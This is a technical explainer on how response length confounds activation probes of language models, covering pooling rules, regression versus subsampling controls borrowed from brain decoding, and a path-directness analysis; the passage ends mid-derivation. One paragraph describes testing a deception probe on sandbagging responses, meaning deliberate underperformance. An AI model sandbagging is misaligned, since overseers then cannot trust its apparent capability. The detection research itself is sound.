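# Controlling for response length when probing a language model's internal states

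## How response length gets into a probe's score

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token, each of the model's layers computes a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it to the next layer. These vectors are the model's activations, which many papers call hidden states. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a 2,000-token response produces about 260 million numbers.

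To find out what information those numbers contain, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a label from activations. Probes are usually linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the products, and training sets the weights so that the sum is high for one label and low for the other. Such a simple probe can do little computation of its own, so when it predicts the label well, the information was probably already in the activations in an easily accessible form.

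To build a probe for whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, a researcher samples many responses from a model, marks each final answer right or wrong, and trains the probe to predict the mark. The probe's score is a readout, which is any single number taken from a response or its activations. A gap is either the difference in a readout between right and wrong answers or the margin by which a probe beats chance.

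The standard measure of that margin is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in four of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Wrong answers to mathematics problems are usually longer than right ones. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, drew ten responses per question from two small reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. On MATH, a set of competition problems, right answers averaged 2,460 tokens for one model and 2,907 for the other, while wrong answers averaged 6,106 and 6,521. Response length here means every token the model generates, including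 its working.

A gap that wide makes length a good predictor by itself. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ranked responses from eight model configurations by length alone, treating shorter ones as more likely to be right. This baseline reached AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.929 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 across all the open-ended mathematics and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Shorter responses are not always more likely to be right, however. On the hard Korean questions of *KAIO* (2025), most models showed no detectable difference in length between right and wrong answers, but GPT-5's right answers averaged 8,807 tokens and its wrong ones 5,532.

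Training a probe rewards any weights that separate the labels, whether they track correctness or something correlated with it, and weights that track length separate the labels well. Length is then a confound, a variable linked to both the label and the readout that could produce the gap without the property of interest. Length can affect the score through the token's position, the rule for pooling tokens, the content of longer texts, and an estimate of length present in the activations before the response begins.

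### Token position

The simplest readout uses the activations at the last token. As *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains, each token's activations in the models discussed here draw on all the tokens before it, so the last token's activations can summarize the whole response. But the last token of a 6,000-token response is at position 6,000, and activations clearly encode position, so they also carry information about the response's length.

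In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models shorten sentences and saved the activations at every generated token. They then trained a small neural network to predict from a single activation vector how many tokens the model had generated so far. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the network explained 95% of the variance in that count using the output of the second layer's attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier tokens. This rose to 99% when the instruction also gave a number of tokens to delete. In *LARFT*, a study of instructions that ask for a set length, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) recovered the length of a finished response from its last token's activations in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was high from as early as layer 2.

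Moon and colleagues worked with one-sentence summaries, so their result doesn't show how precisely a model distinguishes position 6,000 from position 6,100. But length can affect a correctness probe's score without much precision when correct and incorrect responses differ by 3,600 tokens on average.

One could instead read the model's internal state at the same position in every response, such as the 200th token. This removes the difference in position, but the responses then differ in how complete they are, because the 200th token comes late in a short response and early in a long one.

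### Pooling

Many probes score every token and then combine the scores, which researchers call pooling. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes the common rules. Mean pooling averages the scores, and max pooling keeps the highest. A softmax rule takes an average weighted towards high-scoring tokens, and another rule averages the scores within a sliding window and keeps the highest average.

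Pooling can help because a sign of error may sit in a few tokens far from the end of the response. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which tests detectors of fabricated statements on long answers, max pooling had the highest average score in all six conditions. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it beat probes at fixed positions by 6.8 to 21.8 AUROC points (hundredths of AUROC). On one model, Mistral-Nemo, its lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 points at a 256-token limit to 12.1 at 1,024. A real signal held in a few tokens would produce that pattern, but length could also produce part of it if longer answers contained more fabrications.

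Suppose a feature, a component of the activations that switches on for one kind of content, fires on 0.1% of tokens in both right and wrong answers. If tokens are independent, the chance that it never fires in T tokens is 0.999^T, which is 0.82 for 200 tokens and 0.14 for 2,000. The feature therefore fires at least once in 18% of 200-token responses and 86% of 2,000-token responses. If every right answer has 200 tokens and every wrong one has 2,000, a readout that records only whether the feature ever fired identifies wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.84, even though the feature has nothing to do with correctness.

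Scores that vary continuously do even worse under max pooling. Suppose each token's score is an independent draw from the same distribution in both groups. A 200-token response and a 2,000-token response together make 2,200 draws, each equally likely to be the highest, so max pooling ranks the long response higher with probability 2,000/2,200, or 0.91. For responses of 2,460 and 6,106 tokens, the average lengths for one of the models in Su and colleagues' experiment, the same calculation gives 0.71. Averaging scores over sliding windows before taking the maximum does not help much, because the short response has room for ten separate 20-token windows and the long one for a hundred, which is the same ten-to-one ratio. The averaging does shrink the noise relative to any real signal.

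Mean pooling stops the upward drift but leaves the spread dependent on length. If each token's score has variance σ² and tokens are independent, the sum of T scores has variance Tσ². Dividing the sum by T divides the variance by T², so

Var(mean) = Tσ² / T² = σ² / T.

The standard deviation of the mean is 0.071σ at 200 tokens and 0.022σ at 2,000. If the means follow a bell curve, an alarm threshold 0.1σ above the common average flags about 8% of the short responses and about four in a million of the long ones. The AUROC stays at 0.5 in this case because both groups' means are spread symmetrically around the same average.

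When a feature is rare, response length can affect even the AUROC, because AUROC compares ranks, which can differ between groups with equal averages. In a 200-token response, the earlier example feature's mean is zero 82% of the time and at least 1/200 otherwise. In a 2,000-token response, its mean is above zero 86% of the time but almost never as high as 1/200. If each long response is paired with each short one, the long response has the higher mean in 71% of pairs and ties in 11%, so the AUROC is 0.76 even though the feature's average rate is the same in both groups.

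Neighbouring tokens in real text tend to have similar scores, so the variance of a response's mean score is larger than σ²/T, as if the response had fewer tokens. The comparison between short and long responses still roughly holds as long as both are much longer than the stretches over which scores stay similar.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes that detect harmful content in Google's models, reports that one common design triggered too often on long contexts because of its softmax weighting. The remedy was a hard maximum, which also keeps a short harmful passage from being averaged away. The calculation above still applies, since longer text gives a maximum more chances of a high score. Whether this effect outweighs the gain has to be measured.

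Switching the pooling rule changes more than how much response length affects the score. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction fitted at the last token always did worse with max pooling, which applies it to every token, because mid-text activations have different averages and spreads from those at the last token. This result doesn't show how a direction fitted on all tokens would have done.

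In an informal experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the experimenter trained a deception probe on role-played dialogues and tested it on 912 responses, some honest and some sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Averaging activations over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.221, well below chance. Averaging over only the last four tokens, with a probe trained the same way, gave 0.577. The experimenter then replaced every response with one short fixed sentence that stated the chosen answer. This raised the AUROC to 0.428 under whole-response averaging but lowered it to 0.385 under four-token averaging. These changes can't be attributed to length alone, because the fixed sentence also removed the reasoning and formatting, and on an earlier model from another family the edit made almost no difference under whole-response averaging.

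### Content that accumulates

Longer text contains more of most things, such as restarts, intermediate results and expressions of doubt. Suppose a model writes one hedging word per hundred tokens whether or not its answer is right. A right answer of 2,460 tokens then contains about 25 hedges and a wrong answer of 6,106 tokens contains about 61, so counting hedges seems to detect doubt. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in responses from Qwen3-8B to MATH-500 and found that the count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. Length alone reached 0.868 on the same responses.

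Accumulated content can affect a probe's score even when the probe is applied to a single token, because the last token's activations depend on all the earlier text and may encode, for example, that the response has backtracked four times. This differs from the pooling problem, which comes from the rule for combining scores. Dividing a count by length corrects for accumulated content only if the content builds up at a steady rate.

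A readout that adds up token scores has the same weakness. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) scores an answer by adding up how much more likely each token is under one hypothesis about the writer than under another. The sum grows with the length of the answer, and some of the models that wrote the answers wrote longer ones than others. When the author removed length by regression, the AUROC for single answers changed by at most 0.01 in every comparison but one. It fell from 0.88 to 0.81 in the test that distinguished text by a model prompted to love owls from text written without a prompt. The author kept the raw sum for the main results, arguing that length was a fair clue because the method was not given information in advance about which writer was wordier. That is reasonable if the goal is only to detect the owl prompt, but not if the score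 is meant to support a claim about what the activations represent.

### A length estimate before the first token

Some probes use the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything, so there are no response positions, pooled scores or response contents for length to affect. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses such a probe to predict whether a model's code will pass or fail, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gives 0.657, and the probe still reaches 0.842 after prompt length is removed from the activations. This is a sound control for prompt length, but the activations also contain an estimate of how long the coming response will be, which is a different quantity.

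Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested for such an estimate in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used seven datasets: two counting tasks, in which the prompt fixes the length, and five sets of ordinary questions and problems. For each prompt they let the model respond, recorded the number of tokens, and trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations of all layers at the prompt's last token. The comparison was a constant guess at the median length, the best that any single number can do when the measure is average absolute error. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens of error, were these:

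| Dataset | Constant guess | Probe at the prompt's end |
|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a given number | 150.2 | 5.3 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 58.7 | 42.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 166.3 | 115.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 204.2 | 117.2 |
| OpenThoughts-1k (long reasoning) | 212.2 | 141.7 |
| TriviaQA (short facts) | 57.9 | 44.2 |

The probe had a lower error than the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset tested. On the natural-language datasets, its error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of the constant guess, so its estimates were informative but coarse.

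No probe can eliminate part of the remaining error, because a model that samples its words writes a response of a different length each time. Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten new responses to each GSM8K test prompt from Llama-3.1-8B. On average, a response's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens. The probe closes 69% of the gap between the constant guess's error and this 34.8-token average. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary closes 34%, so just over half of the probe's improvement goes beyond those surface features. Removing prompt length from the activations, as in the code study, would probably preserve much of the probe's estimate.

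The estimate also changes as the model writes. A second probe, trained at every token to predict how many tokens remained, had an average error of 36.6 tokens on the same model and dataset, compared with 44.0 for counting down from the estimate at the end of the prompt. In Qwen3-4B's GSM8K responses, the second probe's prediction jumped by an average of 72.8 tokens at the 55 places where the model wrote "Wait", and fell by 0.7 at comparable places elsewhere. The jump may reflect an expectation of more work, or only the probe's response to the word "Wait"; the experiment does not distinguish between the two. Either way, a correctness probe could pick up this signal instead of correctness itself, because models tend to retract statements when an answer is going wrong.

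Merzouk and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B while it generated responses. As they varied the strength from strongly negative to strongly positive, mean length went from 155 tokens to 283, compared with 227 without the intervention. They ran no control with a random direction, and they note that steering along a direction does not show that the model uses it in normal operation. Whether the model uses this estimate matters little for the confound, because a probe can exploit information in the activations even if the model does not.

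A larger reservation is the range of lengths tested. Merzouk and colleagues stopped generation at 1,024 tokens and discarded unfinished responses, which for Llama-3.1-8B were about 15% of the MATH responses and over 30% of those for OpenThoughts-1k. Correct answers in Su and colleagues' MATH experiment average more than twice that limit. Zhang and colleagues add some support from longer texts. Their training data included requested lengths of up to 4,000 words, and in Qwen2.5-7B the length of the final response became readable from the first generated token at around layer 10. None of these experiments measured the length estimate at the start of a 10,000-token reasoning trace.

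### Why wrong answers run longer

The four routes distort a probe's score only if response length is related to error. That relationship can arise in three ways, and the cause determines whether controlling for length removes unwanted variation or part of the effect under study.

In the first arrangement, a hard problem makes the model write more and, separately, makes it more likely to fail. Length raises or lowers the readout by one of the routes above, so the readout predicts error even though neither length nor error causes the other. Su and colleagues found that a model's responses were shortest on questions it got right in all ten attempts and longest on questions it got wrong in all ten. Responses also got longer with difficulty when correctness was held fixed. One of their models averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions that both models always got right, and 2,833 on questions that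 it always got right and the other did not.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap, because the gap persists among responses to the same problem. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two distilled reasoning models and kept the problems with at least one right and one wrong response. Wrong responses were longer than right ones to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger. This suggests that the property being probed, here correctness, affects length, which in turn affects the probe's score. For example, a model may make a mistake early, detect an inconsistency, and keep writing. Length would then be a mediator, a variable through which correctness affects the score.

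*Re²* (2026) proposes this mechanism and tests part of it. The experiment cut off wrong responses after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had the model continue from there. For most of these responses, continuing from the first 20% was already markedly less accurate than starting afresh. So the damage often comes early, though the experiment does not measure how much of the extra length results from it. Su and colleagues suspect that length also contributes to errors, because long responses accumulate new mistakes. When they ranked the ten responses to each question by length, accuracy peaked between the shortest and the fourth shortest, then declined.

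A token limit links length to error regardless of how well the model reasons. A response that reaches the limit before giving its final answer is marked wrong because of its length. *PAEC* (2026), on a training method that rewards verified answers, notes that a verifier cannot reliably reward such a response, and reports that about a tenth of responses were cut off at 3,072 tokens early in training. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of truncated responses from 9.6% to 3.2%. The share from which the software could extract no answer fell by almost the same amount, from 9.8% to 3.3%. Even high limits cut off some responses to hard problems. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the reasoning models in Althoubi's study ran out on fewer than 1% of MATH-500 responses but on 8% to 11% of responses to AIME, a harder competition. The limit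 of about 8,000 tokens in Su and colleagues' experiment must also have cut off a fair number of responses, since wrong MATH answers averaged over 6,000 tokens.

Long responses can score worse for reasons other than truncation. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small reasoning model scored worse when its outputs grew very long, and repeated the evaluation with the token limit doubled from 32,000 to 64,000. The decline remained, and the truncation rate barely changed because most responses that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second. These responses may have gone wrong long before they were cut off, which would make them another case of errors lengthening the text.

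### Three families of control

Residualising uses regression to predict a quantity, such as the probe's score or each number in the activation vector, from response length, and then subtracts the prediction. This removes the kind of relationship with length that the regression can fit, commonly a linear one, but may leave other kinds.

Matching controls for length by restricting which responses are compared. Length-matched subsampling keeps a subset in which right and wrong answers have the same distribution of lengths. Stratified binning compares right and wrong answers within narrow ranges of length and averages the results. Both methods drop responses at lengths where all the answers are right or all are wrong, as often happens among very long responses.

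A within-problem comparison compares one model's right and wrong responses to the same problem, which holds difficulty fixed. It requires problems that the model answers correctly in some responses and incorrectly in others. It does not control for length, and in the *ShorterBetter* experiment the right and wrong responses differed by more than 5,000 tokens on average.

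## Regression and subsampling compared in brain decoding

Neuroscientists face the same problem in decoding, which means training a classifier to predict something about a person from a brain scan. A scan gives one number for each voxel, a small cube of tissue, so like an activation vector, it may contain several kinds of information at once. Men's brains are larger than women's on average, so a classifier that predicts gender from a scan may be using overall brain size rather than local differences in structure.

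Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, used this example to compare regression with subsampling. They had scans of 122 women and 95 men, with 412,473 voxels in each grey-matter map and 128,340 in each map of white-matter tracts. They trained a linear classifier with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts (folds) and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a chance level of 0.5 here.

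Brain size correlated with gender at 0.59 when estimated from grey matter and 0.65 when estimated from white matter. A classifier given only brain size, the counterpart of a length-only baseline, scored 0.81 and 0.78 respectively. A good control was expected to lower the full classifier's score without taking it below chance, but only one of the three controls did so.

| Control for brain size | People kept | Score |
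|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | Up to about 0.85 |
| Subsampling until brain size and gender no longer correlate significantly | 117 (grey matter), 131 (white matter) | Often higher than with no control, especially for grey matter |
| Regression fitted on the whole dataset | 217 | Below chance in every white-matter analysis and some grey-matter ones |
| Regression fitted on the training folds | 217 | About 0.70, and above chance in every analysis |

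Snoek and colleagues also considered giving the classifier brain size as an extra input. In an ordinary regression, adding a confound as a predictor isolates the contribution of the other predictors. But decoding studies report accuracy, and a classifier given brain size can use it to make predictions, so high accuracy would not show whether the information came from brain size or the other inputs.

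### Fitting the regression on all the data or on the training folds

Both versions of the regression treat each voxel separately. For person i, let xᵢ be the voxel's value and cᵢ the person's brain size. The regression estimates an intercept a and a slope b, and the classifier receives only what the regression fails to predict:

corrected xᵢ = xᵢ − a − b·cᵢ

In the whole-dataset version, the researcher estimates a and b from all 217 people, corrects every scan, and then starts cross-validation. In the cross-validated version, the researcher splits the data first, estimates a and b from the nine training folds, and uses those estimates to correct both the training and test scans. The researcher then repeats the process for the next test fold.

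The whole-dataset version uses test data to prepare the training data. Such a leak usually makes accuracy look too high, but here it makes accuracy too low. Suppose two men have equally large brains and two women have equally small ones, so that brain size and gender correlate perfectly. One voxel has the values 5 and 3 in the men and 4 and 8 in the women. A regression on all four people predicts each group's average, 4 for the men and 6 for the women, which leaves corrected values of +1 and −1 for the men and −2 and +2 for the women.

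Suppose we train the classifier on the first man and the first woman. His corrected value is +1 and hers is −2, so the classifier learns that higher values indicate a man. In the test pair, the man has −1 and the woman has +2, so the classifier gets both wrong. This reversal is inevitable because the corrected values in each group add up to zero, so if the training men are above their group's average, the test men must be below it.

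When fitted on the training pair alone, the regression predicts 5 for a large brain and 4 for a small one. Subtracting these predictions leaves both training values at zero, so the classifier has nothing to learn from and can only guess on the test pair. Chance accuracy is the right result here because the data cannot separate gender from brain size.

When the confound correlates less strongly with the label, the reversal is only partial, but it adds up over many features. Snoek and colleagues simulated between 1 and 1,000 features of pure noise and a confound whose correlation with the label ranged from 0 to 1. After whole-dataset regression, accuracy fell further below 50% as the number of features or the correlation increased, reaching 0% with 1,000 features and a perfect correlation. Cross-validated regression kept accuracy at chance throughout. The published version, *How to control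 for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019), describes the cross-validated procedure as the only method tested that "appears to appropriately control for confounds".

The same reversal can hide a real signal, so a null result after whole-dataset regression is hard to interpret. Snoek and colleagues suggest this may have happened in a study by Todd and colleagues, who decoded which of two rules a person was following. After they regressed out reaction time across the whole dataset, decoding was no longer above chance. A later group accounted for reaction time earlier in the analysis and found widespread decoding.

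*Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (More, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2021) compared the two versions of regression on people left out of the cross-validation. The task was to predict sex from brain activity at rest, with brain size and age as confounds. The training sample had 377 people, and a separate sample from the same project had 54. One set of 160 features measured how closely activity matched within each brain region, and another set of 12,720 measured how activity in pairs of regions rose and fell together. Without confound control, the cross-validated AUROCs were 0.838 for the first set and 0.874 for the second.

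Both versions of regression lowered performance. After whole-dataset regression, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for men and women) was close to chance. Cross-validated regression gave estimates that were higher and closer to the results on the 54 new people. With so few people, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the new sample is better evidence for the ranking of the two methods than for any exact score.

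More and colleagues attribute the low scores to more aggressive removal of the confound and note that another group had recommended whole-dataset regression for that reason. However, thorough removal alone could bring accuracy down to chance but not below it. The reversal between training and test data explains both the near-chance scores in their experiment and the below-chance scores in the gender study.

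The same problem arises with activations, because it depends on the number of features relative to the number of cases. Suppose each response has 4,096 activations that vary independently and contain no information about correctness, and that length correlates with correctness at 0.5. A classifier assigns each response to the closer of two averages, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. With whole-dataset regression and ten-fold cross-validation, its expected accuracy would be about 35% with 1,000 responses and 43% with 10,000, so the bias remains even with a sample that would be very large for a brain study. Real activations correlate with one another and so behave like a smaller number of features, which should make the bias weaker than in this example.

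The choice between the two versions of regression matters much less when a researcher regresses length out of a single number, such as a probe's score. In another simulation by Snoek and colleagues, with 200 cases and only five features, both versions gave about the same accuracy as data without the confound.

A regression fitted on training data may work poorly on new data if the relationship with the confound differs there. More and colleagues trained their models on people aged 22 to 37, then applied them to 484 people aged 6 to 85 who were scanned on a different machine. They tried four ways of removing the confounds from the new scans, and none was consistently best across the two feature sets. A length correction fitted on responses to school arithmetic could fail in the same way on competition problems, where responses are much longer.

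### Why discarding cases can raise accuracy

Subsampling made gender easier to predict in the study by Snoek and colleagues, even though it discarded 40% to 46% of the participants and should have removed one of the classifier's main clues. To find out why, they generated 1,000 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 cases and a single feature, and examined the one in which subsampling raised accuracy most. Accuracy there rose from 0.589 to 0.801. The classifier got 75% of the discarded cases wrong but only 20% of the retained ones. An increase that large is not typical, but in the real data the discarded brain scans were also harder to classify than the retained ones, however many voxels the classifier used.

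The selection rule uses only the label and the confound, but it can still remove the cases that are hard to classify. Suppose a language model readout is 2 points higher for right answers and also rises by 1 point for every 2,000 tokens of length. If right answers average 2,000 tokens and wrong ones 6,000, both groups have an average readout of 3 (2 + 1 for right answers and 0 + 3 for wrong ones), so the readout doesn't separate them. Balancing the lengths means discarding mostly short right answers and long wrong ones. A classifier would confuse these, because the short right answers have low readouts for their group and the long wrong answers have high ones. Once the lengths are balanced, the average readouts of the two groups differ by 2 points.

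Whether that increase is a bias depends on what the researcher wants to know. Snoek and colleagues consider it a bias and call the procedure indirectly circular, because the researcher uses the data to decide which data to analyse. They also suggest that the retained cases may no longer represent the population. This second interpretation seems more accurate, since the researcher selects cases without using the feature. In the example above, the 2-point gap correctly describes the difference between right and wrong answers of equal length, but the readout alone would not help identify wrong answers among ordinary responses.

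*Confounds in neuroimaging* describes a related drawback of matching, using the example of predicting sex when physical strength is the confound. If a researcher matches men and women on strength, most of the strongest and weakest people drop out of the sample, so the classifier trains on a narrower range of strength than it will later be used on. Matching responses on length narrows the range of lengths in the same way.

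Subsampling had the opposite effect in a study of alcohol misuse. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* (Rane, de Man and colleagues, 2022) used scans from a project with about 1,182 participants to predict which of them would misuse alcohol by age 22. The confounds were sex and recruitment site. The study compared regression with two ways of balancing the data. Undersampling discards cases from the over-represented group, as in the gender study, while oversampling repeats cases from the under-represented group until the proportions match.

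After undersampling, the prediction of binge drinking was no longer statistically significant. Rane and colleagues attribute this to the loss of roughly 100 to 250 training cases. They chose oversampling for their main analysis, with final accuracies of 73% to 78%. They repeated cases only in the training data. If copies of one person's scan were in both the training and test data, the classifier could recognise the copy, which would inflate its accuracy.

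Snoek and colleagues reject balancing by subsampling because it can raise accuracy, whereas Rane and colleagues reject it because it lowered theirs. These results are compatible because losing cases makes a classifier worse, but the remaining cases may be easier or harder than average, so accuracy can rise or fall overall. The signal in the alcohol study was weak, which makes losing data more harmful.

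The loss from subsampling is mostly a small-sample problem. Researchers can generate more responses from a language model, whereas adding a participant to a brain study requires a new scan. Subsampling still changes the population being studied, however many responses there are. Oversampling adds no new information. If a dataset has only twelve right answers above 8,000 tokens, repeating each one fifty times balances the dataset, but those twelve responses still determine what the probe learns about long right answers.

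### What linear regression leaves for a nonlinear classifier

Snoek and colleagues recommend cross-validated regression, which is linear and so leaves nonlinear relationships with the confound in the data. Rane and colleagues trained two linear and two nonlinear classifiers and found that, after regression, the nonlinear ones could in some cases still predict a person's sex or recruitment site from the corrected scans. The nonlinear classifiers also predicted alcohol misuse better, so switching to linear ones to avoid this problem would have reduced accuracy.

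Mean-pooled scores, for example, vary more among short responses than long ones. If both groups have the same average score, a regression on length has no slope to remove, so the difference in spread remains. A linear classifier given those scores cannot use that difference, but a nonlinear one can learn that scores far above or below the average usually come from short responses.

Regression can also put information about the confound into a feature that had almost none, an effect called confound leakage. Suppose a feature is 1 when a certain kind of content is present and 0 when it is absent. The content appears in 8% of right answers, which all have 2,000 tokens, and in 12% of wrong answers, which all have 6,000. The feature is nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, since the best rule based on it classifies 52% of a balanced sample correctly.

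Regressing the feature on length subtracts 0.08 from every right answer and 0.12 from every wrong one. Among answers without the content, the right ones now have a value of −0.08 and the wrong ones −0.12. A rule that labels every answer above −0.10 as right correctly classifies all the right answers and 88% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 94%. The rule works because the correction added information about each response's length to the feature, and in this example length is enough to identify the label.

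Standard ways of training a linear probe would not find this rule. After the correction, the feature has the same mean in both groups, so logistic regression (a common choice for linear probes) gives it a weight of zero. A decision tree, which classifies by applying one threshold after another, would find the rule. Fitting the correction on the training folds does not help, because the test responses receive the same subtraction. The AUROC is also vulnerable, since using the corrected feature directly as a score for right answers would give a value of 0.89.

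The leak is largest for features that take the same value in many responses, because after the correction those responses differ only in the amount subtracted. Most activations vary continuously, and their ordinary variation would hide a difference of 0.04. But some methods break activations down into features that are zero most of the time, and the corrected value of every zero is an exact function of length.

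Rane and colleagues used a check that can detect both problems. For each control, they ran the same classifiers on five tasks: predicting alcohol misuse, sex and site from the brain, and predicting misuse from sex and from site. A control that corrects the scans should reduce predictions of sex and site from the brain to chance, while one that balances the sample should reduce predictions of misuse from sex and from site to chance. For a probe, the equivalent check is to try to predict response length from the corrected activations on held-out responses. This check has to use the same type of classifier as the probe, because a linear classifier would miss information about length that only a nonlinear probe can use.

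## Residualising the path shape of reasoning traces

When a researcher uses regression to remove the effect of length from a single number per response, the shape of the fitted curve and whether to remove length from the label as well matter more than the choice of folds. The results of a study of how activations move during reasoning depend on both choices.

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, asked whether reasoning models process hard problems differently from easy ones or only for longer. They paired six reasoning models with five instruction-tuned baselines, which have no special training in long reasoning; two of the reasoning models shared a baseline. Four of the reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The other two were QwQ-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning.

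Each model attempted 1,500 problems five times: 500 competitive programming problems, 500 from MATH, and 500 satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether any assignment of true and false meets a list of conditions. Gjølbye and colleagues estimated difficulty from the successes and failures of 32 models, using the Rasch model:

P(model j solves problem i) = σ(θⱼ − bᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the problem's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The estimates agree only moderately with existing labels. Their rank correlations are 0.55 with ratings from the programming site Codeforces, 0.42 with MATH's difficulty levels and 0.56 with the number of conditions in a puzzle.

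The researchers saved the activations of five layers at every tenth token. At one layer, these vectors h₀, h₁, …, h_T form a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. Directness is the straight-line distance between the ends of the path divided by the length of the path:

D = ‖h_T − h₀‖ / (‖h₁ − h₀‖ + … + ‖h_T − h_{T−1}‖)

A straight path scores 1, and a path that returns to its starting point scores 0. The path covers only the working, which is the marked thinking block in a reasoning model and the text before the answer in a baseline. Length in this study is the number of tokens in the working.

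### Why longer paths are less direct

If a path has T steps of length s in independent random directions, the squared distance between its ends is the sum of the squared steps, Ts², plus cross terms that average zero. The ends are therefore about s√T apart, while the path is sT long, so directness is about 1/√T. It falls from 0.1 at 100 steps (1,000 tokens) to 0.025 at 1,600 steps (16,000 tokens). A model that took the same kind of random walk on every problem, but with more steps on hard ones, would look less direct on hard problems.

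Activations may lose directness even faster. A token's vector depends heavily on which token it is, so the path probably jumps around within a bounded region instead of drifting away. In that case the first and last points are about as far apart as any two neighbouring points, and directness is about 1/T, or 0.01 at 100 steps and 0.0006 at 1,600.

Let Δ be the distance between the ends and s̄ the average step. Then directness is exactly

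D = (Δ / s̄) / T.

When two traces have the same number of steps, the more direct one has end points that are farther apart relative to its average step size. This is a narrower property than "moving efficiently towards an answer", and it depends heavily on two tokens, the first and the last in the sample.

### The reversal after correction

For each problem, model and layer, Gjølbye and colleagues averaged directness over the five attempts. Then, separately for each model and layer, they regressed it on the logarithm of mean length:

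D = β₀ + β₁ log N + residual

They kept the residual and calculated its Spearman correlation with difficulty. A Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of raw values, so it measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another increases. The main results are medians across the five layers.

In competitive programming, the median correlation between difficulty and directness for the reasoning models was −0.73 before correction and +0.41 after it. All six models changed sign. The corrected medians in the three domains were these:

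| Problems | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| MATH | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe a reversal in all three domains, but on MATH the relationship mostly disappears. In one check that measured length by the number of sampled steps, the MATH value went from −0.523 to +0.030 for QwQ-32B and from −0.538 to −0.033 for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The relationship does reverse on satisfiability, but it also reverses in the baselines, so reasoning training can't be the cause. The evidence that reasoning training changes the path therefore comes mainly from competitive programming.

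### What a change from −0.73 to +0.41 requires

Write r for a correlation, b for difficulty, D for directness and N for log length. The correlation between difficulty and corrected directness is

(r_bD − r_bN · r_DN) / √(1 − r_DN²).

This is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for the rank correlations in the study. The product r_bN · r_DN is the raw correlation expected if difficulty were related to directness only through length. A reversal means the raw correlation is negative but less negative than this product.

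Correcting for length can reverse the reported correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness, or remove it, depending on how strongly length correlates with directness. If difficulty correlates with length at 0.85 (an invented figure) and length correlates with directness at −0.95, the product is −0.81. The raw correlation differs from this by only 0.08, but dividing that difference by √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31, gives a corrected correlation of +0.25. If length instead correlates with directness at −0.85, the product is −0.72 and the corrected correlation is −0.01.

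The reported values also limit what the unknown correlations can be. The residual is uncorrelated with length, so the squares of difficulty's correlations with the residual and with length cannot add up to more than 1. Difficulty's correlation with the residual is 0.41, so its correlation with length is at most 0.91. With these values, the formula allows a change from −0.73 to +0.41 only if length correlates with directness at about −0.95 or more strongly. Log length must then explain at least 89% of the variance in directness, and the +0.41 is difficulty's correlation with a residual that contains at most 11% of it. For QwQ-32B, which went from −0.704 to +0.411, log length must explain at least 87%.

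A sign change in such a small remainder can still be real. *Causation, not collinearity*, a paper on models of how brain size evolved, argues that a sign change after adjustment is not a problem in itself. Bias arises when the regression conflicts with a plausible account of what causes what.

One plausible account would produce the reversal without any change in how the model reasons about hard problems. Suppose difficulty makes traces longer, and so does wandering, meaning any aimless detour. Wandering also makes the path less direct than its length alone would. With w for wandering and suitable units,

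N = b + w and D = −N − kw, where k is positive.

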